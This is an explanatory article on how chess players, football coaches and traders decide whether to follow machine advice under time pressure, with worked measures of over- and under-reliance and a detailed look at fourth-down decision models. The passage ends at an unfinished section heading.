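# Human deference to AI strategic advice in time-pressured competitive settings

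## Strategic advice from machines in chess, sport and trading

Deference to a machine adviser means following a computer's recommendation instead of one's own first judgment. Deciding when to defer is difficult for chess players, sports coaches and financial traders because they have limited time and an opponent benefits if they decide badly. In this section, the *adviser* is the machine that recommends a decision (or, in some experiments, a person in that role), and the *expert* is the player, coach or trader who receives the advice and has to act.

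On 25 January 2026 the Denver Broncos led the New England Patriots 7–0 in the second quarter of a game for a place in the Super Bowl, the final of American professional football. Denver was 14 yards from the Patriots' goal line, with one try left to gain one yard. Denver's head coach, Sean Payton, could send out his kicker for three likely points, or use the last try to go for the yard and keep playing for a touchdown, worth six points and usually a seventh. If the try failed, the Patriots would get the ball and Denver would score nothing.

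Two public statistical models differed on the choice. According to NESN's *Did Sean Payton Mess Up With Controversial Decision Vs Patriots* (2026), going for it raised Denver's chance of winning from 67.2% to 69.3% in ESPN's model. The 4th Down Decision Bot, run by Ben Baldwin of The Athletic, favoured the kick, by 66% to 64%. Payton went for it and the pass fell incomplete. Snow stalled both teams in the second half, and Denver lost 10–7. NESN's *ESPN Analyst Blasts Sean Payton's Poor Coaching Decision In Patriots Win* (2026) reported that the television analyst Booger McFarland called it a poor coaching decision and added, "I don't care what analytics say".

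*Inside Sean Payton's fourth-down Patriots-Broncos call* (Wickersham, 2026) describes advice that reached Payton through a person and ahead of time. On Saturday mornings Evan Rothstein, Denver's director of game management, reviews key moments of the previous week's games with the coaches, then gives a data-backed opinion on what to do in a similar situation. Payton makes the decision. A week before the Patriots game, he had said "Kick it" when he saw another team pass up a short kick on television.

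Coaches are also criticised for taking the cautious option. In November 2026, Liam Coen of the Jacksonville Jaguars chose to kick a field goal from the 9-yard line with just over three minutes left. It cut the deficit to 23–18, but the other side then ran out the clock. Coen defended the decision by saying that "everything said" to kick (Alper, 2026, *Liam Coen*). Experts who want such a defence ready may follow advice without believing it.

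### The three settings

In a serious chess game, each player has a clock that runs only during their turn, and a player whose time runs out normally loses. The time allowed ranges from a minute or so for a whole game online to around two hours in the slowest tournaments, and players who use most of it early must rush later. A *chess engine* is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. The best known, Stockfish, plays far better than any human. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) uses chess as its test case partly because people play significantly worse than engines and so could benefit from their help.

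Because engines are so strong, researchers can also use them to score human moves. They compare the move a person played with the engine's choice and measure the difference, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. *AI & Chess decisions* reports such an analysis of the top 20 players from 1985 to 2021. Their moves improved closely in step with the engines, without any sudden jump. This correlation is consistent with players learning from engines but does not prove it, because training methods and competition also changed over those years.

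What chess cannot easily supply is a grandmaster weighing live advice in a game that counts. The rules of competitive play forbid outside help of any kind, and a player caught with an engine faces a ban. The chess evidence on deference therefore comes from experiments, from training, and from special events such as the 1998 match in León, Spain, in which Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each had a computer at the board. (Correspondence chess widely permits engines, but its players have days for a move.)

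Some researchers test advice on simulated players instead of humans. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses models trained on large numbers of online games and tests which suggestions improve the simulated player's results. When only one suggestion is allowed, the best choice in its analysis is the move after which that player, continuing unaided, can expect the best result. Stockfish's first choice may be different because it is based on perfect play afterwards. A simulation can show which advice would help a player who follows it, but not whether a real player with two minutes left would follow it.

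American football gives a team four tries, called downs, to advance ten yards. On fourth down the coach can kick for goal, punt the ball far downfield to the opponent, or "go for it" as Payton did. Models turn this into a comparison of *win probability*, a side's estimated chance of winning from a given situation. If *p* is the chance that the try succeeds, then

W(go) = *p* × W(after success) + (1 − *p*) × W(after failure),

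and the model computes the same kind of average for a kick. Band and Abdoo (2021), in *Introducing the Next Gen Stats Decision Guide*, work through a case from the 2020 season. The Indianapolis Colts were level with Houston at 20–20, with 3:21 left and about a quarter of a yard to gain. The model gave them an 81% chance of gaining it and a 42% chance of scoring from a 54-yard kick. Those chances led to a win probability of 69% for going and 56% for kicking. The Colts went, gained the yard and won. Even on the model's own figures the try would have failed about one time in five, and the recommendation would have been no worse for it.

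Coaches in the National Football League (NFL) have about 40 seconds between plays, according to Axios' *The NFL's Surface tablets get an AI upgrade* (2025). The league's deputy chief information officer, Aaron Amendolia, told Kell (2025), in *Why the NFL drafted Microsoft's gen AI*, "We can't wait 30 seconds for your prompt to return a result." According to the NFL's *Sideline Technology*, both teams use identical tablets with no internet access or added apps, and a dashboard in the coaches' booth includes percentages forecasting whether a play will succeed. Axios reported that the league did not let the software suggest plays when it introduced these AI features in 2025.

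The hardest choice a baseball manager regularly faces is when to replace the pitcher. The current pitcher tires and the next batter may hit him well, but a pitcher who leaves the game cannot return. Before Major League Baseball banned the practice in July 2026, some clubs ran their own software on dugout tablets. The software's recommendations included substitutions and which pitches to throw, according to a league memo quoted in ESPN's *MLB restricts using dugout iPads for AI-assisted in-game strategy* (2026). *MLB Reportedly Outlaws Use of Dugout iPads to Access AI* (Sam, 2026) cites an estimate from The Athletic that as many as a third of clubs had used the tablets for at least one such purpose.

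Traders in shares, bonds or currencies receive a machine's advice as a *signal*, which is a forecast that a price will rise or fall, turned into a recommendation to buy, sell or stay out, sometimes with an amount. The price moves while the trader decides. If other firms' models have found the same pattern, the chance to profit can disappear in seconds, though slower strategies leave hours or days. Profit or loss is often a poor test of the advice, even though it looks like a clear one, because a price can rise for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Markets generally allow live advice, and many firms let programs trade without anyone approving each order.

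| Setting | How soon does the expert learn who was right? | Can anyone know the right answer? | How far is the machine ahead? | Do the rules allow live advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Right after the game, from an engine | Largely yes | Far ahead of every human | Normally no |
| Football, fourth down | The play ends in seconds, but the merit of the call can stay in dispute | Only as an estimate | Strong on averages, unclear in a single case | Probabilities yes, AI play suggestions no |
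| Baseball, choice of pitcher | The same day, though one game proves little | Only as an estimate | Unclear | Not from clubs' own software on dugout tablets, since July 2026 |
| Trading | From seconds to months | Rarely, because luck and skill mix | Depends on the market and the model | Generally yes |

Chess has the best measurements, but its rules normally forbid live advice. In trading, advice is freely available, but hardly anyone can tell afterwards which of it was good. This limits how well findings from one setting apply to another. A chess player who ignores Stockfish is almost always making a mistake, whereas a coach who ignores a model that favours one option by two percentage points may only be making the choice that another model would recommend.

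### Terms for good and bad deference

*Over-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts. If a training program includes 20 bad recommendations in a chess player's exercises and the player adopts five of them, over-reliance is 25%. *Under-reliance* is the share of correct advice that a person rejects, counting only cases where their own first answer was wrong. Cases where the first answer was right are left out because the person didn't need the advice. If the same player first chooses a losing move in ten positions, sees the engine's correct move each time, and keeps the losing move in four, under-reliance is 40%.

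Both measures require someone to record what the expert would have done alone, and figures from real contests seldom include that. Band and Abdoo report that when their model favoured going for it by at least two percentage points, NFL teams did so only 31% of the time in 2017 and 53% in 2020. These percentages measure agreement with the model. They don't show that under-reliance fell, because the guide became public only in 2021, so no coach in 2017 was rejecting its advice, and nobody recorded the coaches' initial judgements. When the same model favoured a punt by two points or more, coaches punted at least 98% of the time, but that agreement need not involve any deference, since they punted in those situations anyway.

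Two further terms describe tendencies that may or may not lead to errors in a given case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a trader might approve a purchase because the signal reads "buy", without noticing that the model was given a price with a misplaced decimal point. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even though it is better than the alternative, often after seeing the machine err. For example, a coach might abandon his fourth-down chart after one failed try, even though its recommendations have been better than his own decisions over several seasons.

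That definition includes the condition "although it is better." McFarland's remark about analytics sounds like algorithm aversion, but there was one model on each side, and nobody had shown that the machine's advice was the better option. An *override* is an expert's decision to act against the machine's recommendation. The term is neutral because some overrides are mistakes and others save the game.

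An expert has *meaningful judgment* when he can tell good advice from bad often enough, and has the time and authority to act on it, so that his presence improves decisions. For example, a coach may know that his chart assumes the regular quarterback, the player who directs the attack and throws the passes. When a substitute is playing, the coach lowers the chart's estimated chance of success and kicks. His judgment is meaningful because, over many games, such adjustments win him more than they lose. A trader who must approve 40 orders a minute has the authority but not the time. Payton, who did have a substitute quarterback that day, had the authority and enough time to think, but one play cannot show whether he can tell good advice from bad often enough.

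Whether people can spot bad advice depends partly on the system giving it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that a system that makes strong recommendations but cannot identify when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence. If every recommendation comes in the same confident tone, an expert has to find the bad ones unaided.

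### What the clock and the opponent add

In ordinary life, someone who doubts advice can ask for a second opinion or sleep on it. In a contest, the clock makes delay impossible or harmful, and extra time helps only if the expert has something useful to do with it. Payton got more time by calling a timeout, of which a team has three in each half. He had first called a running play but switched to a pass during the timeout, and the Patriots then lined up in a defence that gave it no chance. "I wish I'd stayed with the initial play call," he told Wickersham. Two days later, Denver Sports reported, he still seemed to regret the play more than the choice to go for it.

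Chess provides larger samples for studying how time pressure affects thinking. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes two programs that imitate human players, one with access to the clock and one without. In positions where the human was critically short of time, the program without the clock played better than the human level by 14.9 centipawns a move, while the program with the clock came within 1.4. The researchers then gave the program with clock access 183,426 positions from real time trouble, but set the clock to show ample time. Its blunder rate fell from roughly the human level to 9.0%. This suggests that time pressure, more than the difficulty of the positions, caused many of the blunders, although the test used imitations of human players and did not give real players more time. Cerioli (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than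 humans in chess*, found that human games with longer time limits tend to have more entangled positions, which suggests that players take on more complexity when they have time to manage it.

Neither result concerns advice directly. But checking a recommendation takes time that the expert also needs for other tasks, so a hurried expert will probably check less. Time pressure alone does not determine whether the expert then accepts bad advice or ignores good advice.

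Advice is less dependable against an opponent, because a model learns from what rivals did before and rivals have good reason to do something else. Payton said of the Patriots' defence that what they had shown on film "wasn't the look we got". A trading signal similarly becomes less reliable once enough competitors act on the same pattern.

Competition also makes caution risky. Torey Lovullo, manager of baseball's Arizona Diamondbacks, told reporters that AI had not affected his team so far, then added, in a remark ESPN carried, "You better get on it, or you're going to get rolled over by it." A team that stops to check every recommendation falls behind one that acts at once if the adviser is good, but gains from its rival's haste if the adviser is bad. Experts often have to decide how much to check before they know whether the adviser is good.

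## How to measure whether an expert follows advice too much or too little

Measuring deference requires a record of four things for each decision: the expert's first answer, the AI's advice, the expert's final answer and, when it can be known, the right answer. The first answer has to be recorded before the expert sees the advice, because experts can't reliably say afterward what they would have done without it.

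A football coach can say "go" or "kick" before the analyst reads out the model's figure, while an assistant notes the coach's first and final calls and the seconds left. A chess trainer can have a pupil enter a move, show the engine's choice and then let the pupil change the move. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains results from such a procedure, in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles, choosing their own move before receiving AI assistance.

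### Counting only the disagreements

If a player wants to castle, the engine recommends castling and the player castles, nobody can tell whether the player deferred. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice. They sort the rest by who was right. Advice is *useful* here if it is right and the expert's first answer was wrong, and *harmful* if it is wrong and the first answer was right. Then

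under-reliance = useful advice rejected ÷ useful advice received

over-reliance = harmful advice accepted ÷ harmful advice received.

In this count, accepting wrong advice means giving up a right answer. Wrong advice that merely repeats the expert's own mistake stays out of the calculation, because the expert would have made that mistake anyway. (With more than two options, expert and adviser can also be wrong in different ways. A switch from one wrong answer to another affects neither rate.)

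One person can do badly on both rates, since they come from different cases. A trader may hold on to shares despite a correct sell signal, and the next day drop a sound objection to a buy signal. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The group that saw the AI's verdicts without explanations showed both faults. It followed 29.6% of the useful advice and resisted 71.9% of the harmful advice, so its under-reliance was about 70% and its over-reliance about 28%. Telling these people to trust the AI more would probably have reduced their under-reliance but increased their over-reliance, because participants who reported more trust followed more of the useful advice but resisted less of the harmful advice.

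These figures are group averages from a task with no opponent, in which people do little better than chance. A group that mixes stubborn and credulous people could produce the same two figures, so a trainer should calculate both rates for each person.

### When the advice is a number

Some advice is an estimate, such as a price or a chance of success, and the expert can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is

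weight on advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

Suppose a coach puts the chance of gaining a yard at 50%, the model puts it at 70%, and the coach settles on 56%. The coach has moved 6 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. A negative weight means the coach moved away from the advice. If the model had also given 50%, the formula would divide by zero, which is the numerical version of the castling problem.

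The weight measures how much someone changed their estimate, not whether they were right to change it. If the true chance was 52%, the coach's first estimate was closer than his final one. He may also change his estimate a lot without changing his decision, because both estimates favour going for it.

An average weight on advice can hide how individuals responded. If ten traders have a mean weight of 0.3, each may have moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or three may have adopted it in full while seven ignored it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied widely between studies and between people. In some studies, people declined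 advice more often than they compromised. An analyst should report the share of each response alongside the average.

### An invented example with 100 decisions

Suppose an expert makes 100 decisions, each between two options such as kicking and going for it. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's first answer right | 52 | 8 |
| Expert's first answer wrong | 28 | 12 |

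An expert who ignores the advice gets 60 of 100 cases right, and one who always follows it gets 80. Perfect selection, where the expert settles on the right answer whenever either the expert or the AI had it, gets 88. In the other 12 cases, the expert and the AI chose the same wrong option.

Now suppose the expert accepts half of the useful advice (14 of 28) and a quarter of the harmful advice (2 of 8). The score is 52 + 14 + 6 = 72. The advice has raised the expert's score by 12 points, but following all of it would have raised the score to 80.

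How good would the expert's judgment have to be to beat obedience? Each piece of harmful advice rejected gains a point over the obedient expert, and each piece of useful advice rejected loses one. Even an expert who catches all eight harmful recommendations can afford to reject only seven useful ones, so he must accept more than 20 of the 28, or 71%. If he still falls for a quarter of the harmful advice, he must accept more than 22 of the 28, or 79%. Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition, which in the terms used here is

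(1 − over-reliance) × harmful advice received > under-reliance × useful advice received.

As the adviser improves, it gets harder for an expert to do better than someone who follows every recommendation. If 39 recommendations are useful and one is harmful, an expert who rejects the harmful one does better only if they also accept the other 39.

The score of 72 doesn't show what went wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The invented expert accepted 16 recommendations in 36 disagreements. If all 16 had been useful, the score would have been 52 + 16 + 8 = 76. Of the 16 points missing from perfect selection, then, 12 come from accepting too little and four from accepting the wrong advice. An expert who accepted 16 recommendations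 at random would score about 69 on average, so this one's judgment was worth about three points. That is a real skill, though far too small to pay for refusing advice 20 times. (Guo and colleagues define the ceiling by what a perfectly rational person could achieve with the information available at the time, which would normally be below 88.)

Following advice too often or too rarely needs a different remedy from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance when explanations failed to help. But correcting only how often participants followed the AI would have improved their results very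 little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and a warning to trust it less would not have helped them identify those questions.

Small samples make these rates imprecise. An expert who accepts two of eight pieces of harmful advice has an over-reliance rate of 25%, but by the standard exact calculation the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 65%. A good adviser seldom gives harmful advice, so the cases most useful for measuring over-reliance accumulate slowly in ordinary records. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

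### An experiment with tournament players

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured over- or under-reliance. Twenty of them used novices, so studies of trained people working against a clock are a valuable exception. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023, in a separate room and outside their games.

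The players had to judge who stood better in positions from past games, and by how much. The four possible answers were an advantage of 0.7 or 2.4 pawns for White or for Black. Chess engines supplied the right answers. Each player did two rounds of ten positions, with eight minutes per round, an average of 48 seconds per position. After each round, the player received one adviser's answers to the same ten positions and had four minutes to revise. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the player's 40 initial and revised answers at random and paid $10 if it was correct.

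Both advisers were human. The strong adviser was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, and was rated 2,335, higher than any participant. He was right on 75% of the positions. The weak adviser, an unrated casual player, was right on 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every player had one round with each adviser. Some players were told whether the advice came from the strong or the weak adviser, while the others were told only that either was equally likely.

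The paper divides the players into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half. After strong advice, the higher-rated half improved from 41.2% correct to 50.8%, and the lower-rated half from 32.9% to 42.5%. Copying the master's answers would have given everyone 75%, so the lower-rated half had more to gain, but both halves improved by 9.6 percentage points. After weak advice, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.4% in the higher-rated half and from 29.4% to 26.1% in the lower-rated half, but these drops are small enough to be due to chance.

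Bouacida and colleagues also estimated how much players lost by not following strong advice. They compared actual results with a rule under which players follow the adviser if the adviser's share of right answers is higher than the player's own share before advice. When the adviser was unknown, the rule used the average of the two advisers, 45%. With strong advice, higher-rated players would have scored 22.0 points more under this rule than they actually did, and lower-rated players 30.0 points more. The two groups achieved about 30% and 24% of the available gain, respectively.

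The size of the forgone gain should be treated with some caution, because the researchers had not planned this calculation in advance. They did not expect players to take so little advice. The figures also count only the rounds with strong advice, but a player who always followed an unknown adviser would have copied the weak one too and lost points. Fairer figures come from players who knew the advice was from the master. Among them, the forgone gain was 21.1 points for the higher-rated half and 27.7 for the lower-rated half. Both losses are still large, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

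The next table covers only cases in which the player's first answer differed from the adviser's.

| Adviser | Players | Kept own answer | Took the adviser's answer | Changed to another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, identity known | Higher-rated | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Strong, identity known | Lower-rated | 46.8% | 39.2% | 14.1% |
| Weak, identity known | Higher-rated | 83.9% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
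| Weak, identity known | Lower-rated | 78.8% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| Unknown | Higher-rated | 79.7% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Unknown | Lower-rated | 64.3% | 27.3% | 8.5% |

Players used the adviser's rating when they had it. They kept their own answer about half the time when they knew the advice came from a master, and about four times in five when they knew it came from an amateur. When players didn't know the rating, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. A rating doesn't help an expert with a single machine adviser decide which recommendations to follow, because the good and bad ones carry the same rating.

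The shares in the table are not under-reliance rates, because the master was wrong on a quarter of the positions and some of the players who kept their own answers were right to do so. To get the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, an analyst would have to split each row by who was right. The results still show that these players followed the master far too little, whatever the psychological cause.

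### What a human adviser can tell us about machines

Bouacida and colleagues chose human advisers because chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion. The experiment also used engines to determine the correct answers, so an engine adviser would have given participants those answers.

The experiment is therefore informative about an adviser who is clearly better than the expert but often wrong. A fourth-down model or a trading signal fits that description more closely than Stockfish does. The experiment also shows that people with years of training can pass up most of the benefit of such advice, even when they had money at stake and a strong hint about whom to believe.

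The study cannot show how often the same players would have rejected advice from a machine. Pride may make players less willing to defer to another player than to a program, or a program's reputation may make them stop checking its advice. A master's mistakes are also likely to look familiar to a tournament player, while a model can fail in ways that no human would, for instance because of a wrong input. The participants had no opponent and assessed positions instead of choosing moves, and a bad answer meant losing a chance at $10 rather than a game.

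### How measurements mislead

The most common mistake is to judge advice by its outcome. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an analyst would need more than 8,000 decisions of each kind to reliably distinguish a 69% chance of winning from a 67% chance using only wins and losses, which is more than any coach makes in a career. A fair evaluation judges the advice by what the expert and the adviser could know when the decision was due.

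Measuring whether an expert follows advice too much or too little requires a standard for the right answer. In chess an engine can supply it, as in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020). In football the standard is usually another estimate. If that estimate comes from the adviser's own model, the test is circular, because every override counts as an error. A second model built independently is better, although both may share the same uncertainty about the underlying chances. In trading, the firm should decide in advance what will count as right, such as the return after costs by the end of the day. Otherwise someone can pick the time span that makes the trader or the signal look better.

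Some decisions have no defensible right answer. For these, an analyst can report how often the expert switched to the AI's advice, but should not call switching over-reliance or refusing to switch under-reliance.

Even a good answer key can mislead if it only sorts decisions into right and wrong, because, as Guo and colleagues point out, such a count treats a near tie like a glaring error. A coach who overrides the model three times, losing half a percentage point of win probability each time, has lost less than one who overrides it once and loses ten points. Where the data allow it, the analyst should add up the losses, in win probability, centipawns or money, as well as count the wrong decisions.

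Often nobody recorded the expert's first answer, before they saw the advice. Researchers can instead withhold the advice on a random subset of decisions and see how the expert does alone. This gives the average effect of the advice, but not what the expert would have done without it in any single case. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on decisions that people made unaided and using it to estimate the missing first answers. In chess, programs that imitate human players could do this.

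Asking for a first answer can change the behaviour under study. People may cling to an answer once they have given it, and Schemmer and colleagues think this may partly explain why their participants followed so little useful advice. Bouacida and colleagues consider it unclear whether the procedure increases or decreases advice-taking overall. A player who looks modestly over-reliant in training, where he sees the engine's move only after choosing his own, could be much more over-reliant when he sees it immediately.

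The procedure fails when the expert and the machine work out an answer together over many exchanges, as when a trader builds a case for a purchase with a chatbot, because there is no single first answer to compare. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how an average person would have done each machine-assisted step alone, then calculating the share of steps that the tool saved. The paper tested the measure on 40 freelance programmers, half with one hour for a task and half with four. The score averaged 0.451 under the short limit and 0.308 under the long one, while the share of AI-written code that people kept did not clearly differ between the groups. The score measures how much work people handed over, but not whether they should have, and the method has not yet been shown to work for coaches or traders.

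The last error is to count agreement as deference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final decisions that match the machine's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the machine's answer. In the invented example, the expert and the machine agreed from the start in 64 of 100 cases, and the expert switched in 16 of the other 36. The agreement fraction is therefore 80% and the switch fraction 44%. An expert who never looked at the advice would still have an agreement fraction of 64%.

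The same confusion can affect the rates researchers call over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used a definition based only on the advice and the final answer. By that definition, the invented expert ends up with the machine's wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, an over-reliance of 70%, and departs from its right answer in 14 of 80, an under-reliance of 17.5%. With his first answers included, the rates are 25% and 50%. A trainer using the looser definition would tell this expert to be more sceptical, when his main fault is refusing good advice. By the same definition, his over-reliance would be 60% even if he had switched the machine off.

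## How to check the advice itself: fourth-down decisions in American football

When an expert and a machine disagree, either may be wrong. In football, the right decision can only be estimated, so judging whether a coach was wrong to reject the advice means checking the advice too. Fourth downs are useful for learning how to do this because researchers have more than 20 seasons of recorded plays, several public models and a long debate about where those models fail.

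### The chance of success that justifies a try

The win-probability formula for a try can be turned into a rule for the coach. With W_success, W_fail and W_kick for the team's win probability after a successful try, after a failed one and if the coach decides to kick, going for it is right when

*p* × W_success + (1 − *p*) × W_fail > W_kick.

Subtracting W_fail from both sides and dividing by W_success − W_fail, which is positive, gives

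*p* > (W_kick − W_fail) / (W_success − W_fail).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Its numerator is what the team gives up if it tries and fails instead of kicking, and its denominator is the difference in value between success and failure.

In an invented case, W_kick is 0.52, W_fail is 0.44 and W_success is 0.62. The threshold is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 44%. A coach who expects to gain the yard half the time should go for it.

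An error of 0.02 in the model's figure for the kick can change the decision. If the true value is 0.50, the threshold falls to 33%. If it is 0.54, the threshold rises to 56%, and the coach with an even chance should have kicked. The same error in W_fail would move the threshold to 37.5% or 50%. But if all three figures are too high by the same amount, the threshold doesn't change, because the rule uses only the differences between them. A model that predicts winners well can therefore still be poor at comparing a kick with a try.

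The rule also helps a coach and an analyst find out what they disagree about. A coach with an injured quarterback may accept all three win probabilities and dispute only *p*. A coach who thinks his defence will stop the opponent even if the attempt fails is disputing W_fail.

### The evidence that coaches kick too often

The best-known early evidence comes from *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005), which covers first-quarter decisions in the 1998 to 2000 seasons. Romer measured the options in expected points instead of win probability, a reasonable substitute early in a game but not late in one. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so he estimated their chances of succeeding from third-down plays.

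Romer's clearest case is a team two yards from the goal line. A field goal was worth 2.4 points, after allowing for the kickoff that follows, and a touchdown was worth 6.4. A failed try was worth about 1.5 points because it left the opponent beside its own goal line. The threshold, calculated from points instead of win probabilities, is (2.4 − 1.5) ÷ (6.4 − 1.5), or about 18%. The actual chance of scoring was about 43%, and Romer estimated that trying would have raised the team's chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams in his sample faced this decision nine times and kicked every time. Nine cases is a small sample, but he found the same caution across the field.

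In a later study, Yam and Lopez examined what would have happened if teams that kicked on fourth down had gone for it instead. They matched each kick with a fourth-down attempt made in similar circumstances, such as the score, time left and field position, and compared how win probability changed afterwards. They estimated that bolder decisions would have added about 0.4 wins per team in a 16-game season.

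One of the two, Lopez, then found a flaw in the comparison. In the public records, "fourth and one" covers every distance up to almost two yards. For *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (2019), Lopez used exact distances from chips in the ball and the players' shoulder pads. On fourth and one, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards, while teams that kicked needed 0.98. Tries from a few inches succeeded about 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the longest tries in that category.

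When Lopez repeated the study on the 2017 to 2019 seasons with the rounded distances, bolder decisions were worth 0.35 wins a year. With the exact distances, they were worth 0.22. Both figures cover only plays on which a public model, the New York Times 4th Down Bot, advised going for it. Some of the apparent timidity was coaches responding to the exact distance, which they could see but the rounded data left out. The estimated gain from following the advice was still positive after the correction, at 2.2 percentage points per play, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 3.4. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a review of the field, reports near-universal agreement that NFL teams had been too conservative, and includes this caveat about how much.

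Coaches have since become more willing to go for it on fourth down. Ruscio and Guiliano (2021) report in *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions* that teams went for it more often in both 2018 and 2019 than in any season from 2001 to 2017. In *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, the analytics company Pro Football Focus counts a record average of 30.75 attempts per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. The season is now one game longer, but attempts per game still rose from about one to 1.8.

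Whether coaches' decisions match the models' advice is a separate question, and the answer depends on the model and on which plays it covers.

| Model | Seasons | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's chart | 2001–19 | Agreement on all fourth downs | 65.5% |
| New York Times 4th Down Bot | 2001–19 | Agreement on all fourth downs | 64.8% |
| Ruscio and Guiliano's model | 2001–19 | Agreement on all fourth downs | 66.1% |
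| Next Gen Stats | 2017 and 2020 | How often teams went for it when the model favoured it by two points or more | 31% and 53% |
| PFF's model | 2021–25 | Each team's agreement over five seasons | From 71.6% (Dallas) to 81.2% (Buffalo) |

The overall agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because kicking is an easy decision on most fourth downs. Ruscio and Guiliano's model recommended a kick 69.1% of the time, so a coach who always kicked would have agreed with it more often than real coaches did over the 19 seasons. When the model favoured going for it, coaches did so only about 16% of the time.

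A team can also have a high agreement rate without going for it often. In PFF's figures for 2021 to 2025, Seattle made 90 fourth-down tries, the fewest of any team, and Cleveland made 187, but their agreement rates were almost the same, at 79.8% and 79.4%.

Ruscio and Guiliano also found that teams whose decisions matched their model's advice won far more games, with a correlation of 0.80. This does not show that following the advice caused the wins. A team that is ahead faces many fourth downs on which kicking is obviously right, so it may agree with the model more often because it is winning. Similarly, teams that went for it more also lost more games, probably because teams that are behind have to take chances.

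This is also a reason to be cautious about rankings of the boldest coaches. At the end of October, Smith (2026) reported in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more than Dan Campbell* that Chicago's Johnson had overtaken Detroit's Campbell, although Campbell had just gone for it from his own 24-yard line late in a game against Green Bay. Two weeks later, Smith (2026) put the Detroit and New England coaches at the top in *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches*. Such rankings count fourth-down tries without showing how many were the right decision.

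### How certain the recommendations are

A model's recommendation depends partly on which games happened to be in its data. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) set out to measure how much in *Analytics, have some humility*. Their data had 229,635 first-down plays from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same final result. They estimate that the data is therefore about as informative as half that many independent plays.

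Brill and colleagues drew a new set of games at random from the old set, allowing repeats, and resampled the drives within each game in the same way. They then rebuilt the model on the new data and noted what it recommended. They did this 101 times. If 95 of the 101 versions favour going for it, the recommendation hardly depends on which games were in the data, but if only 55 do, a slightly different set of games could have reversed it. They call a recommendation confident when at least 83% of the versions agree with it and uncertain when fewer than 67% do. Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% of the recommendations were confident and 27% were uncertain.

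Brill and colleagues give the example of a 2023 game in which New England trailed Indianapolis by four points in the third quarter and needed three yards from the 17-yard line. Ben Baldwin's bot rated going for it a "strong" choice, worth 3.6 percentage points of win probability. Brill and colleagues put the gain at only 1.1 percentage points. They estimated New England's win probability at 39.7% with a field goal attempt, 32.5% after a failed fourth-down attempt and 49.9% after a successful one, so going for it was better if the chance of success exceeded 41%. They estimated that chance at 48%, but the field goal came out ahead in 44% of the rebuilt models, and the 90% interval for the gain ran from −4 to +5 percentage points.

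A large estimated gain can be unreliable. In a Chicago game, a field goal was ahead by 4.2 points, but going for it came out ahead in 40% of the versions. In a Baltimore game, a punt was ahead by only 1.3 points, but the results were consistent enough across versions for the researchers to recommend it with confidence. A coach who heard only the size of each gain would put more trust in the Chicago recommendation, even though it was less reliable.

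Brill and colleagues argue that analysts shouldn't penalise a coach for departing from an uncertain recommendation. That is a fair rule about blame, but it gives the coach no reason to kick. He has to choose something, and unless he knows something the model leaves out, the option with the higher estimate is the better choice. But because the model is uncertain, a little extra information can reasonably change his decision.

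The paper acknowledges that the method also understates the uncertainty. Rebuilding a model 101 times shows how its results vary with the games in the data, but all 101 versions share any false assumption the model makes.

### Is the standard advice too bold?

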